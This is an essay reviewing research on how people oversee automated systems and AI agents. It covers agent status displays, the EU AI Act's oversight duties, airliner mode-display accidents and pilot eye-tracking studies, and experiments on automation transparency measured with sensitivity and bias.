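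**Plover** focuses on what happens when a plan goes wrong halfway. It operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a status bar that stays on the screen and shows what the system is doing (planning, replanning, executing, paused, failed or waiting for the user) separately from the state of the plan (draft, proposal or locked). A user can therefore see that work has stopped because a revised plan needs her approval.

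A timeline below the main view marks each step with an icon for its status (pending, executing, completed, failed or recovering) and shows where the user stepped in. When the plan changes, the old and new versions appear side by side. A revision can change only future steps, so the agent can't rewrite the record of what it has done.

Plover's software also detects when a step is stuck, without using the model. It marks the step as failed and proposes a way to recover only if actions repeat and successive screenshots barely change. Requiring both avoids false alarms when a program is just slow to load.

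To evaluate Plover, the researchers tested it on 38 computer tasks that an earlier agent had reportedly failed. Working alone, Plover did not fully complete 26 of them. The first author then reran those 26 and stepped in about twice per task, for example to point out the right menu. Results improved on 23 of them, and Plover fully completed 17.

That is a good result, but it is weak evidence about ordinary users. The person intervening had helped build the system, and Venkatesan and colleagues present the figure as an upper bound. The study also didn't compare this result with rerunning the 26 tasks or with the same expert using a plainer interface. Plover had completed 12 of the 38 supposedly failed tasks without help, so a second attempt alone might have completed some of the others.

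A separate test suggests why a visible plan can mislead. The researchers compared plans that Plover generated from written instructions with the original sequences of actions. Almost all the steps were executable (a score of 0.97 out of 1), but the plans covered only 62% of the original phases. A planner might find every step sensible and not notice that one was missing. Venkatesan and colleagues worry that visible plans may make people accept progress too readily.

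**Sidecar** is for waits of a minute or so while the agent works and the user has nothing to do. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, but most found its trace (the running record of its steps) hard to read, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing."

Sidecar is a second chat beside the agent's own, where a separate model reads the agent's work and writes two types of short cards. *Explore* cards contain ideas for later. *Decision* cards describe choices the agent made that the user's instructions had left open, each with a link to the evidence. In the researchers' example, an agent building a tool for planning shared meals chose its own formula for the number of dishes per guest. Decision cards come closer to marking an estimate than anything in the protocols.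 A card for the planner might read, "The agent counted the large customer's doubled order as certain."

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried two tasks each, one with Sidecar and one without. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. They also felt more involved in what the agent was doing, and six noticed unwanted decisions while it was still working. But their median rating of mental demand was higher with Sidecar, at 5 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.5, partly because they had to relate each card to the main task.

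The study supports the claim that Sidecar holds people's attention, at least for an hour with a new tool. It is less clear whether Sidecar helps them catch mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors and had no count of the bad decisions that participants missed. Many participants also said they looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code. If the second model fails to flag a bad choice, its cards might draw users' attention away from the code, where they could have found it. Pu and colleagues tested the chat and both types of card together, so the decision cards may have contributed little to the benefit.

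### Commercial products

In the same study, two Google products differed greatly in how much of the work users could oversee. Antigravity, which builds software, showed participants a live trace and the code as it grew. AI Studio, which they used to make videos, showed little more than a spinner until the clip was ready. Participants without Sidecar switched away much more during the video tasks.

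When JetBrains (2025), which makes programming editors, announced support for the Agent Client Protocol, it promised that users could see the agent's plan, review its changes and approve actions. An announcement like this is decent evidence that the product offers these functions, but not that programmers read the plan or spot a bad change in it. Specifications have the same limitation, and a product may also support a protocol but leave most of its optional fields blank. Testing whether the displays work requires watching people use them, preferably on tasks where some of the agent's outputs are known to be wrong.

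### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that orders stock probably wouldn't. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Labels for kinds of action could help people interpret output, though the article doesn't require them. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

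## Cockpit mode displays in accidents and simulator studies

Airliners had status displays long before programming agents did, so aviation researchers have spent decades studying how people use them. On an airliner, the autopilot steers and the autothrottle sets the engines' thrust. Each has several modes, which determine what it controls. For example, one autothrottle mode holds a chosen speed, while another only keeps the engines at idle. The *flight mode annunciator*, a strip of short labels along the top of each pilot's main display, shows which modes are active.

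On a Boeing 777, the strip has a column for the autothrottle, one for left-right steering and one for climbing and descending, plus a field that shows whether the autopilot is on. Active modes appear in green, and armed modes, which will take over when some condition is met, appear in white. The strip therefore combines an action label (such as SPD, for holding a speed) with a status color. *Recommendation 16-3*, an industry committee's advice to the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the strip as the pilots' source for "who is doing what".

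The strip helps pilots avoid *mode errors*, which are actions that would be right in one mode but are wrong in the mode the system is in. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a description of the underlying confusion, in which a crew believe they are in one mode, are really in another, and make the wrong inputs as a result. An *automation surprise* often follows, in which the system does something its operators didn't expect or fails to do something they expected. Office software can produce both. If the planner thinks the agent is drafting orders when it is set to place them, typing "900 units" is a mode error, and the supplier's confirmation email is the surprise.

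### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a relief first officer was observing from a third seat. The events described below come from the summary of the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), and from *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), an article based on the full report.

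1. About five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was some 450 feet too high. The pilot flying had just entered 3,000 feet as the selected altitude, which is where the plane would climb to if the crew abandoned the landing.
2. To descend faster, he selected a mode called "flight level change speed". This mode takes the plane towards the selected altitude. The plane was already below 3,000 feet, so the autothrottle added thrust to climb.
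3. He switched off the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose by hand. Moving the levers changed the autothrottle's mode to HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and doesn't control speed. The annunciator showed the change, but none of the three pilots noted it.
4. At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, exactly the target, but it was falling quickly and the engines were still at idle. The instructor said the plane was on its glidepath.
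5. About five seconds later, the lights beside the runway showed that the plane was too low. The instructor said, "It's low." The pilot flying raised the nose, which slowed the plane further.
6. At 114 knots, the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward. The stall warning went off at 103 knots, 39 feet up. The tail then hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

The label accurately described the autothrottle, but the pilots needed to know whether anything was controlling the speed. The autothrottle had also been in HOLD about seven minutes before the crash, which was safe because the autopilot was keeping the speed at 210 knots by raising and lowering the nose. Once the pilot had switched the autopilot off, HOLD meant that no automatic system was controlling the speed. To work this out from the strip, he would have had to read the autothrottle column, know what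 HOLD does, read the column for climbing and descending, and check whether the autopilot was on.

Noticing HOLD might not have been enough. The pilot flying told investigators he had thought the autothrottle was "always working". One of the investigators writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots believed it should have engaged by itself and kept the selected speed. A pilot who believed that could have read HOLD and still expected the autothrottle to control the speed.

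The NTSB named four probable causes: the badly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. As contributing factors, it listed the complexity of the automatic systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them, the crew's non-standard communication, gaps in training and supervision, and fatigue. Neither list includes the annunciator's design. The investigators called the missed label "not surprising", since research had shown that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

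Two smaller findings also bear on interface design. If the crew had switched off both flight directors (the guidance symbols on the pilots' displays) at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed. They switched them off one after the other, which did not have that effect. The plane's low-speed alert was designed for cruising at altitude and came too late on an approach. The NTSB called for an alert that accounts for height and engine response time. Unlike a mode label, such an alert responds to the danger itself, whichever mode has caused it.

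### Turkish Airlines 1951

Four years earlier, a Boeing 737 had crashed near Amsterdam, killing nine people, after its autothrottle entered a mode that had the same label as another mode. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet while the plane was still on its approach. The autothrottle cut the thrust as if the plane were about to touch down.

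The Board had commissioned a separate study of the crew's side of the accident, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009). Dekker points out that the annunciator showed RETARD, which the 737 uses for two modes. In the descent mode, the autothrottle idles the engines for a while and then normally returns to protecting the speed. In the landing mode, it keeps them at idle and pulls the levers back if a pilot pushes them forward. The autothrottle was in the landing mode, but the label would have looked the same in either.

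The crew needed to descend and slow down, so they expected idle engines. The speed fell for 100 seconds, and for the first 70 this was consistent with their plan. In the last 30 seconds, the speed should have stopped falling and the label should have changed, but neither happened. Dekker cites research showing that people find it very hard to notice that something has *not* happened. The pilots were also working through the landing checklist, a large card that can block a pilot's view of the speed display. The stall warning came at 460 feet, according to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010).

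The word RETARD was a clue, since the strip would normally have shown a speed-holding mode at that point. But the pilot flying was on only his seventeenth flight in a 737. The crew also had reason to think the faulty altimeter didn't matter, because they were using the right-hand autopilot, which had its own altimeter. Their manuals did not mention that the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter.

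Dekker objects to word labels in general. Readers need to know already what the word stands for, and must stop to read it. A word also names a state, so it gives little idea of what the system will do next. He contrasts words with symbols that move as the system does, such as the arrow on a speed display that shows where the speed is heading.

In its final findings, the Board cited a wider range of causes. Aviation Week's *Dutch Safety Board cites 'convergence of circumstances' in 2009 THY 737 crash* lists the altimeter, an approach never properly stabilised, poor reactions by the pilots and insufficient directions from air traffic control. Dekker puts more weight on design and training, though he accepts that others may draw different conclusions from the same evidence about the crew.

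### What accident reports leave out

None of the pilots in the crash near Amsterdam survived, so nobody could ask them whether they had read RETARD on the mode display. Dekker concludes from other research only that it would be unremarkable if they had missed or misunderstood it. The Asiana pilots survived, but none could remember where the thrust levers had been in the final minutes.

Even with better evidence about these two crashes, it would be unclear how many accidents the same labels have prevented, because accident reports don't cover crews who see HOLD, push the levers forward and land normally.

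Voluntary reports add some mode errors that ended well. *CALLBACK*, a newsletter from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, printed one from a crew who didn't notice a mode change, lost a lot of speed and climbed when they should have been descending, but recovered and landed without further trouble. Pilots have little reason, though, to report a mode label that worked. To estimate how often pilots notice labels, researchers need a setting where they know about every mode change and can see where the pilots are looking.

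### Where pilots look

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator while a camera system tracked their eyes. An experimenter played the other pilot.

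When a mode changes, a green box surrounds the new label for ten seconds. The researchers checked whether the pilot had looked at the label by the time the box disappeared, and again ten seconds later. The table combines figures from Dekker's report and *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020). The two sets of figures differ by a point or two.

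| How the mode changed | Label not looked at within 10 seconds | Label not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 53% | 32–34% |
| Automatically, as the pilot expected | 45% | 29–31% |
| Automatically, and less expected | 62% | 40% |

Pilots were most likely to miss the changes they didn't expect, which are the ones they most need a label for. But they also missed about three in ten of the changes they expected. Not all of these were lapses, because a pilot who selects a new heading and sees the plane turn has already confirmed the change. The figures therefore probably overstate how often pilots were unaware of the mode.

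The researchers also tested plainly wrong labels. Three times in each flight, they changed a label to a mode that made no sense for that part of the trip and left it there for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the false label the first time and ten did each of the other two times, for a total of 31 looks out of a possible 60. Only one of those looks led a pilot to call out the error.

This result is a little hard to interpret. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either looked at the label without taking it in, or read it but didn't know the modes well enough to see that it was wrong. A third possibility is that some pilots noticed the error but didn't mention it, especially if the plane kept flying normally and they trusted its behaviour more than its labels.

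In another part of the flight, the researchers tested how pilots responded to a mode label. They put the cruising plane into VNAV ALT, a mode in which it stays level even after reaching the planned point of descent. The pilots needed to change to a similar mode, VNAV PTH, and four of the 20 did so in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT label and done nothing. The remaining seven either hadn't looked, or the eye tracker had lost track of their gaze. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of those who failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why.

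In a second study, by Björklund and colleagues (2006), six complete two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, with the pilots taking turns to fly. Mumaw and colleagues report that there were 521 mode changes, 418 of them with usable eye data. For 40% of those 418, the pilots did not look at the annunciator within 20 seconds of the change.

This is no better than the result for pilots flying with an experimenter, even though each flight now had two working pilots. The comparison is loose because the studies used different aircraft and airlines, but other research suggests why a second pilot might help so little. If each pilot independently missed 40% of changes, both would miss only 16%. But Jarvis, in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked 17 crews and found that the two pilots tended to shift their attention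 in the same way. When the pilot flying looked less at one instrument and more at another, so did the monitoring pilot, so they were likely to miss the same things.

### Three ways to miss a label

These studies make it possible to separate failures that look the same in an accident report.

The simplest failure is not looking at the display. In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, an airline pilot says he has a good idea of the mode whenever he reads the annunciator, but "one of my weak points is I don't always look". After an instruction to climb, he sometimes uses the wrong knob action and wonders thirty seconds later why the plane is still level. When he checks the annunciator, he knows the modes well enough to diagnose the problem at once.

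*Looking without registering* is harder to detect, because an eye tracker still records that the pilot looked at the display. Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why it happens. A pilot's eyes can rest on a display while he listens to the radio or thinks about his holiday. People also overlook things they don't expect. In a famous experiment, nearly half of the viewers who were following part of the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Similarly, a pilot who glances at the annunciator may notice only that it shows some green text, as usual.

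*Reading without grasping the consequence* means that the pilot knows the label but not what it implies. A pilot might recognise VNAV ALT as a vertical mode but not realise that the plane will not descend. Sarter and colleagues tested the pilots' knowledge after the flight and found gaps that helped explain the failures. The Asiana pilots also had such a gap, whether or not they saw HOLD.

Each failure needs a different remedy. A brighter or better-placed label can help someone who isn't looking. In the VNAV ALT test, however, it could have helped at most seven of the 16 pilots who failed to act, because the other nine had already looked. Those nine needed a label that was harder to mistake for another mode's label, or one that stated the consequence, such as "will not descend".

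Asking pilots to concentrate harder is less promising. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that pilots can't maintain full awareness throughout a flight and that urging them to stay vigilant won't fix the problem. Attention to a monitoring task can decline within about 15 minutes. Dekker similarly criticizes the manufacturer's advice after the Amsterdam crash, which he says amounted to telling pilots to mistrust the machine and watch it more closely.

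### Saying the label aloud

A common remedy is to have pilots call out every mode change. The pilot has to read the new label on the annunciator and say it aloud, and the other pilot can object. Airbus and Boeing both recommend announcing changes but leave the exact procedure to airlines.

*Recommendation 16-3* found some support for having crews call out every mode change. In test trials, crews who did so were more aware of the active modes. But airlines told an earlier working group that the practice added to pilots' workload, and that announcing normal, expected changes could be counterproductive. Observers on real flights saw crews miss call-outs, or skip them on purpose, when they were busy. Some airlines tried requiring call-outs, then dropped or narrowed the rule.

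Dekker describes research that measured the same problem on 19 flights. Crews left out about 15% of mode call-outs overall. In the busiest periods, they left out 21 of 40 and didn't make them later. They kept talking to air traffic control as usual. Crews therefore seem to treat mode call-outs as optional when they are short of time, which is also when a missed mode change is most dangerous.

Even a call-out may not mean that anyone has read the label. In the study by Björklund and colleagues, crews made only 146 mode call-outs for 521 mode changes. In 114 of those call-outs, the pilot who spoke hadn't looked at the annunciator first. Pilots often select a mode on a separate control panel, so they may have been announcing the mode they had just selected.

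A call-out made this way confirms the pilot's intention, not the plane's mode. It could still have helped on Asiana 214, where the NTSB thinks the instructor missed the selection of "flight level change" partly because the pilot flying didn't announce it. But a call-out would probably not have caught HOLD, because nobody selected that mode and it engaged as a side effect of moving the levers by hand.

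The committee compared three alternatives to calling out every change. Pilots can point at the label, which is quick but easy to drop under pressure. They can check it silently, but then nobody else can tell whether they checked. They can also combine methods, for instance by calling out only unexpected changes. The committee thinks a combination may work best. The airlines that had tried selective call-outs were still assessing them, and a crew can call out an unexpected change only if they notice it.

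The committee concludes that callouts matter less than whether pilots understand what a mode will do and can anticipate the next one. It recommends training pilots on unexpected mode changes in simulators so they can practise recovering.

### Moving the label

Designers can also put the label where pilots already look. In the studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, pilots making an approach on autopilot spent only 2% to 5% of their time looking at the annunciator. In most of the same studies, they spent about 7% to 9% on the speed display. In one experiment, the time spent on the annunciator rose to 16% when the crew had to break off a landing.

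One proposed design for the 777 keeps the strip but adds green borders around the values that the automation is controlling. For example, the speed has a border while the autothrottle is holding it, and the border disappears if nothing automatic is holding it. A pilot can then see whether the automation is controlling the speed, which the Asiana crew needed to know, without having to combine several abbreviations.

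Researchers tested this design in a simulator with 12 pilots and eight aerospace engineers. Each participant used the old and new displays in five short scenarios and had to call out changes in speed, altitude and mode labels. With the borders, participants took shorter looks at the display and rated their workload lower. The old display worked well enough when there was little to do, and the borders were more useful when people were busy. The engineers adapted to the new design better than the pilots, who had years of practice with the old one.

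These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a crew would have caught HOLD. Shorter looks could mean that participants understood the display faster or that they examined it less closely. Participants had to report changes in the text, not explain what the modes would do, and the published results cover eye movements and workload, not missed changes.

The design would also help with some errors more than others. On Asiana 214, a border would have vanished from the speed display just as the pilot pulled the levers back. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the crew were expecting idle engines, so a missing border might have seemed as normal to them as the word RETARD did. A display of what the autothrottle would do next, such as "thrust stays at idle until landing", could have warned them.

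Even a well-placed label gives pilots only part of what they need to manage modes. Hutchins's *The integrated mode management interface* defines mode management as understanding what modes do, choosing between them and anticipating the changes the system will make by itself. The existing strip shows the current and armed modes, but pilots must mostly rely on their own understanding of what those modes do.

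### From pilots to office users

Airline pilots learn a fixed set of labels, take regular tests on them and fly with a colleague who is supposed to check their work. The stock planner may never have been trained on the agent, and its next update may change the words on the screen. If professional pilots read VNAV ALT without realising what it would do, she could easily misread the Agent Client Protocol's "execute". Like RETARD, that label covers different actions, since it doesn't distinguish running a tested program from running a newly written script.

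She also has fewer other clues if she misses the label. Pilots can see the speed falling or feel the plane climb, and they rely heavily on such evidence. A bad demand estimate gives no such sign, and its consequences may not appear until the warehouse is full.

But she usually has more time than a flight crew. The Amsterdam crew had about half a minute to notice that the speed had fallen too far, and they couldn't stop the plane while they thought. The agent can stop and wait, so a commitment request can block the purchase until she responds, whereas a cockpit label changes whether or not anyone is looking. The eye-tracking figures therefore apply best to passive labels, such as a small "unchecked" beside a forecast, and much less to approval requests, which people see but may get used to clicking through.

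Modes are also a poor fit for much of what agents do. An autothrottle is always in exactly one mode, and Boeing's engineers could list all of them in advance. An agent asked to plan next month's stock might take dozens of different steps, and the label for each may come from a model's own description. The labels on both accident flights correctly showed the autothrottle's mode, but an agent's label can be false. The cockpit studies addressed that failure only by planting false labels, which almost no pilot reported.

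The closest parallel to cockpit modes is an agent with a few persistent settings, such as "suggest only" and "act without asking". With such an agent, the planner could make the Asiana pilot's mistake. For example, if she edited one line of an order by hand, the software might switch off its automatic stock check for the whole order. A small "manual" label would be accurate, but she would be more likely to understand what she had changed if the display said "Nothing is checking this order against current stock", and more likely to see this message if it were beside the quantity.

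## Experiments on showing more of an automated system's state and reasoning

Showing the planner a fuller message is useful only if it helps her make better decisions. Experiments can test this more directly than accident reports, because researchers choose which outputs are wrong and then count how many of the wrong ones people accept. Most of these experiments vary *transparency*, which is how much of an automated system's state, reasoning and expected results the interface shows.

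### Measuring sensitivity and bias

Researchers start from two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and the *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. From these they calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)
- c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If a person accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, d′ is 0, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The value of c is negative if she leans towards accepting outputs and positive if she leans towards rejecting them.

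After her company added a warning label, the planner's sensitivity (d′) barely changed, going from 1.28 to 1.20, but she became more cautious, and her response criterion (c) rose from −0.64 to 0.08.

Suppose she uses a plain display to review 100 outputs, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong, and a fuller display to review a similar batch. The last column shows another way she might have used the fuller display.

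| | Plain display | Fuller display | Fuller display, used more cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| d′ | 1.25 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| c | −0.88 | −1.29 | −0.57 |

For the plain display, z(70/75) is about 1.50 and z(15/25) is about 0.25, so d′ ≈ 1.50 − 0.25 = 1.25 and c ≈ −½(1.50 + 0.25) ≈ −0.88.

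With the fuller display, the planner's sensitivity rises even though she accepts one more wrong output. The improvement comes entirely from four right outputs that she no longer rejects. She is better off only if accepting a wrong output costs less than four times as much as rejecting a right one. If it costs more, the plain display was better. In the last column, she has the same sensitivity but leans less towards accepting, and she catches 16 errors instead of 9.

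d′ can therefore rise without people catching more mistakes. When the hit rate is near 100%, a small change in it can also change d′ a lot, because z changes steeply there. If the planner had accepted 73 right outputs with the fuller display instead of 74, her d′ would have been 1.57.

### A choice between two vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, with adjustments for conditions such as rain along the route. A program called the Recommender proposed one of the two and was right 75% of the time.

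In half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated higher on each factor, with bar graphs of how it had calculated the scores. When a recommendation was wrong, the Recommender had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, so the graphs had a missing symbol or a wrong number. Some right recommendations also contained a harmless mistake, so students couldn't simply reject every plan with a visible error.

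About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%.

The table gives each effect, with its size in brackets as partial eta squared. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect explains, leaving out variation explained by the other effects. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

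| Outcome | More transparency | "Highly" instead of "somewhat" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher (0.34) | Higher (0.23) |
| Correct rejections | No significant change | Fewer (0.23) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | Higher (0.16) | No significant change |
| Leaning towards acceptance | Stronger (0.18) | Stronger (0.47) |
| Time for correct decisions | Shorter (0.09) | Shorter (0.48) |
| Perceived workload | Lower (0.07) | Lower (0.28) |
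| Trust | Higher (0.05) | Not compared |
| Perceived usability | Higher (0.05) | Not compared |

Transparency improved nearly everything except the students' ability to catch wrong advice. Their sensitivity rose because they accepted more of the right recommendations, as with the planner that had the fuller display. The gain in sensitivity looks more modest when measured as Cohen's d, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of scores. It was 0.39 without confidence labels and 0.32 with them, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

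It is a little surprising that students missed as many errors as before, even with the evidence on the screen. This may be partly because an overlooked condition appeared only as a missing symbol, and people are poor at noticing what is absent, as Dekker argued about the crew near Amsterdam. The graphs may also have looked thorough enough to reassure students who did not study them closely.

Earlier experiments found a similar pattern. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two in which transparency mainly increased the acceptance of right advice, and another in which it reduced both correct rejections and sensitivity. In a fourth, transparency helped people reject wrong advice, but only in blocks where they had been told the automation was less reliable. People may study the reasons for advice more closely when they already expect errors.

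### Why the confidence label didn't help

Overall, students with confidence labels did no better on any measure than students without them. They used the labels, since they accepted less of the "somewhat confident" advice. But they rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The accuracy of the recommendations helps to explain this. The two labels appeared equally often, so in 100 missions, about 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were right. A student who accepted everything would have made 75 correct choices, while one who accepted only the "highly confident" advice would have made 65 (45 + 20). Even the "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so the label could help only if it led students to check that advice better.

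Students spent longer on it, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected low confidence to prompt students to check the bar graphs when the graphs were most useful, but found no sign of this. They contrast their result with an experiment on pilots, where confidence displays reduced automation bias. In that experiment, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting all of it was sensible.

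An "unchecked" label on the agent's estimates could have the same weakness. If most unchecked estimates are good, the planner gains little by distrusting all of them, and the label alone doesn't help her find the bad ones.

### Higher stakes and ambiguous reasons

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier vehicle-selection experiment that used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. When the risk was high, they checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

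More transparency did not make participants' decisions more accurate. It led them to check the advice less often, and it removed the extra time they otherwise spent on risky decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display gave participants what they would otherwise have worked out with the calculator. But the calculator let them check the advice independently, while the display gave the aid's own explanation of it. People who rely on a wrong or incomplete explanation instead of checking could do worse.

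The effect of risk is encouraging for commitment requests because it improved error-catching, which transparency often fails to do. This gives some support to showing the planner the price and cancellation deadline before she approves an order. However, Loft and colleagues changed the actual stakes and didn't test different ways of describing them.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing people an agent's reasons prevents complacency, which they measured partly by how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while doing other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Different groups saw different amounts of RoboLeader's reasoning.

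In the first experiment, participants had information about possible dangers on their current route but not on the suggested one. Seeing RoboLeader's reasons made them less complacent. When the display added ambiguous details, they became more complacent again, they performed worse, and their trust in the agent was less appropriate.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons now made little difference to complacency. The ambiguous details still seemed to do some harm, as participants given them decided faster and performed worse. Performance also depended more on individual differences.

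The two experiments suggest that reasons are most useful to people who lack evidence of their own. An explanation of the 1,200 gives the planner something to question if she can't see the sales data, but it adds less if she can see the data and already knows about the large customer's delayed shop. An ambiguous line such as "adjusted for recent signals" could be worse than no explanation, because she would learn that the agent considered something but have nothing to check.

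### Army pilots with an extra panel

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, concluded that a transparent display made the work harder. They had 24 US Army pilots do four tasks at once in a simple desktop simulation: respond to warning lights, retune radios on request, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel tanks. Automation could take over any of these tasks when a model estimated that the pilot was overloaded, and hand it back when the pilot had too little to do.

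Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two designs:

- *Transparent or opaque.* The transparent version had an additional panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in. The opaque version had only a switch for each subtask.
- *Voluntary or forced.* In the voluntary version, a switch changed color to suggest a handover and the pilot decided. In the forced version, the automation took over or returned the subtask by itself.

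Vogl and colleagues report that the panel increased workload (η² = 0.35) and that pilots understood more and could better anticipate what would happen next with opaque displays. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handovers during demanding flying, with transparency available on request or in training.

Their own table of averages contradicts much of this. The largest effect by far was on a score for multitasking efficiency. Vogl and colleagues say they reversed its sign so that higher values would mean more workload. With the sign turned back, efficiency was 0.76 and 0.83 in the two sessions with the panel, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 without it, so the pilots appear to have multitasked better with the panel. They also scored higher on questions about what would happen next (0.72 and 0.54 with the panel, 0.21 and 0.36 without). Workload did not differ significantly on two standard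 rating scales.

Either the table or the conclusion must contain a mistake. Until someone corrects it, the study is poor evidence that transparency raises workload.

The finding on comprehension does match the table. With forced handovers, pilots scored 0.70 without the panel and 0.57 with it. With voluntary handovers, the scores were much closer, at 0.85 without it and 0.82 with it. The benefit of voluntary handovers is also large (η² = 0.58), but one comprehension question asked which subtasks had recently been automated, and pilots who had flipped the switches themselves would find that easier to remember.

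Vogl and colleagues also report better-calibrated trust with voluntary handovers (η² = 0.34), mainly because pilots spent less time watching subtasks the automation was handling. But the automation performed at roughly 80% in every session, so watching it less shows that the pilots trusted it more, not that their trust was more accurate. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

The result still fits the preference of the students in *Assistant or Actor?* who wanted the agent to ask before sending an email. People seem more comfortable with automation that asks first, and they keep better track of what it has taken over.

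### Showing the evidence and placing it well

Some displays show the situation the automation is dealing with instead of its reasoning. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), a talk for NASA, describes a test of one such display with 48 people who had experience in air traffic control. A program advised them on how to keep planes apart. It gave good advice for several blocks of trials, then recommended sending one plane into the path of another.

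An ordinary radar screen shows planes from above, so altitude conflicts are hard to see. Half of the participants also had a side view that showed altitudes. The side view slightly improved routine performance and greatly reduced the harm from the program's first failure.

The side view showed the mistake as a second plane in the way, which is easier to notice than a symbol missing from a graph. The planner's equivalent would be a chart of past sales beside the estimate of 1,200. But the comparison can't separate the effect of transparency from the effect of better information, because a side view would help controllers see height conflicts even without an advice program.

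In his talk, Wickens describes a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier experiments) which found that the more automation did for people, the better they performed in routine conditions and the worse they performed when it failed. Automation that recommends or carries out decisions therefore carries more risk than automation that only analyses a situation. This supports the stage model's emphasis on separating analysis from decision, and it suggests that an agent's proposed overrides need clearer marking than its summaries.

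Where the information appears also seems to matter. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) summarises the details. The participants were licensed operators. In the first two experiments, the interface showed automatic activity mostly next to the equipment concerned, with spoken messages and some dedicated displays. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and found the work less demanding.

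In the third experiment, an agent-like system started up the whole plant, and separate screens listed what it was doing. The screens did not lower the operators' workload, and operators noticed fewer problems in the plant with them than without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the screens drew their attention away from the plant. This resembles the worry about Sidecar, the side chat that many users watched instead of the agent's code. However, the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so either could explain the result.

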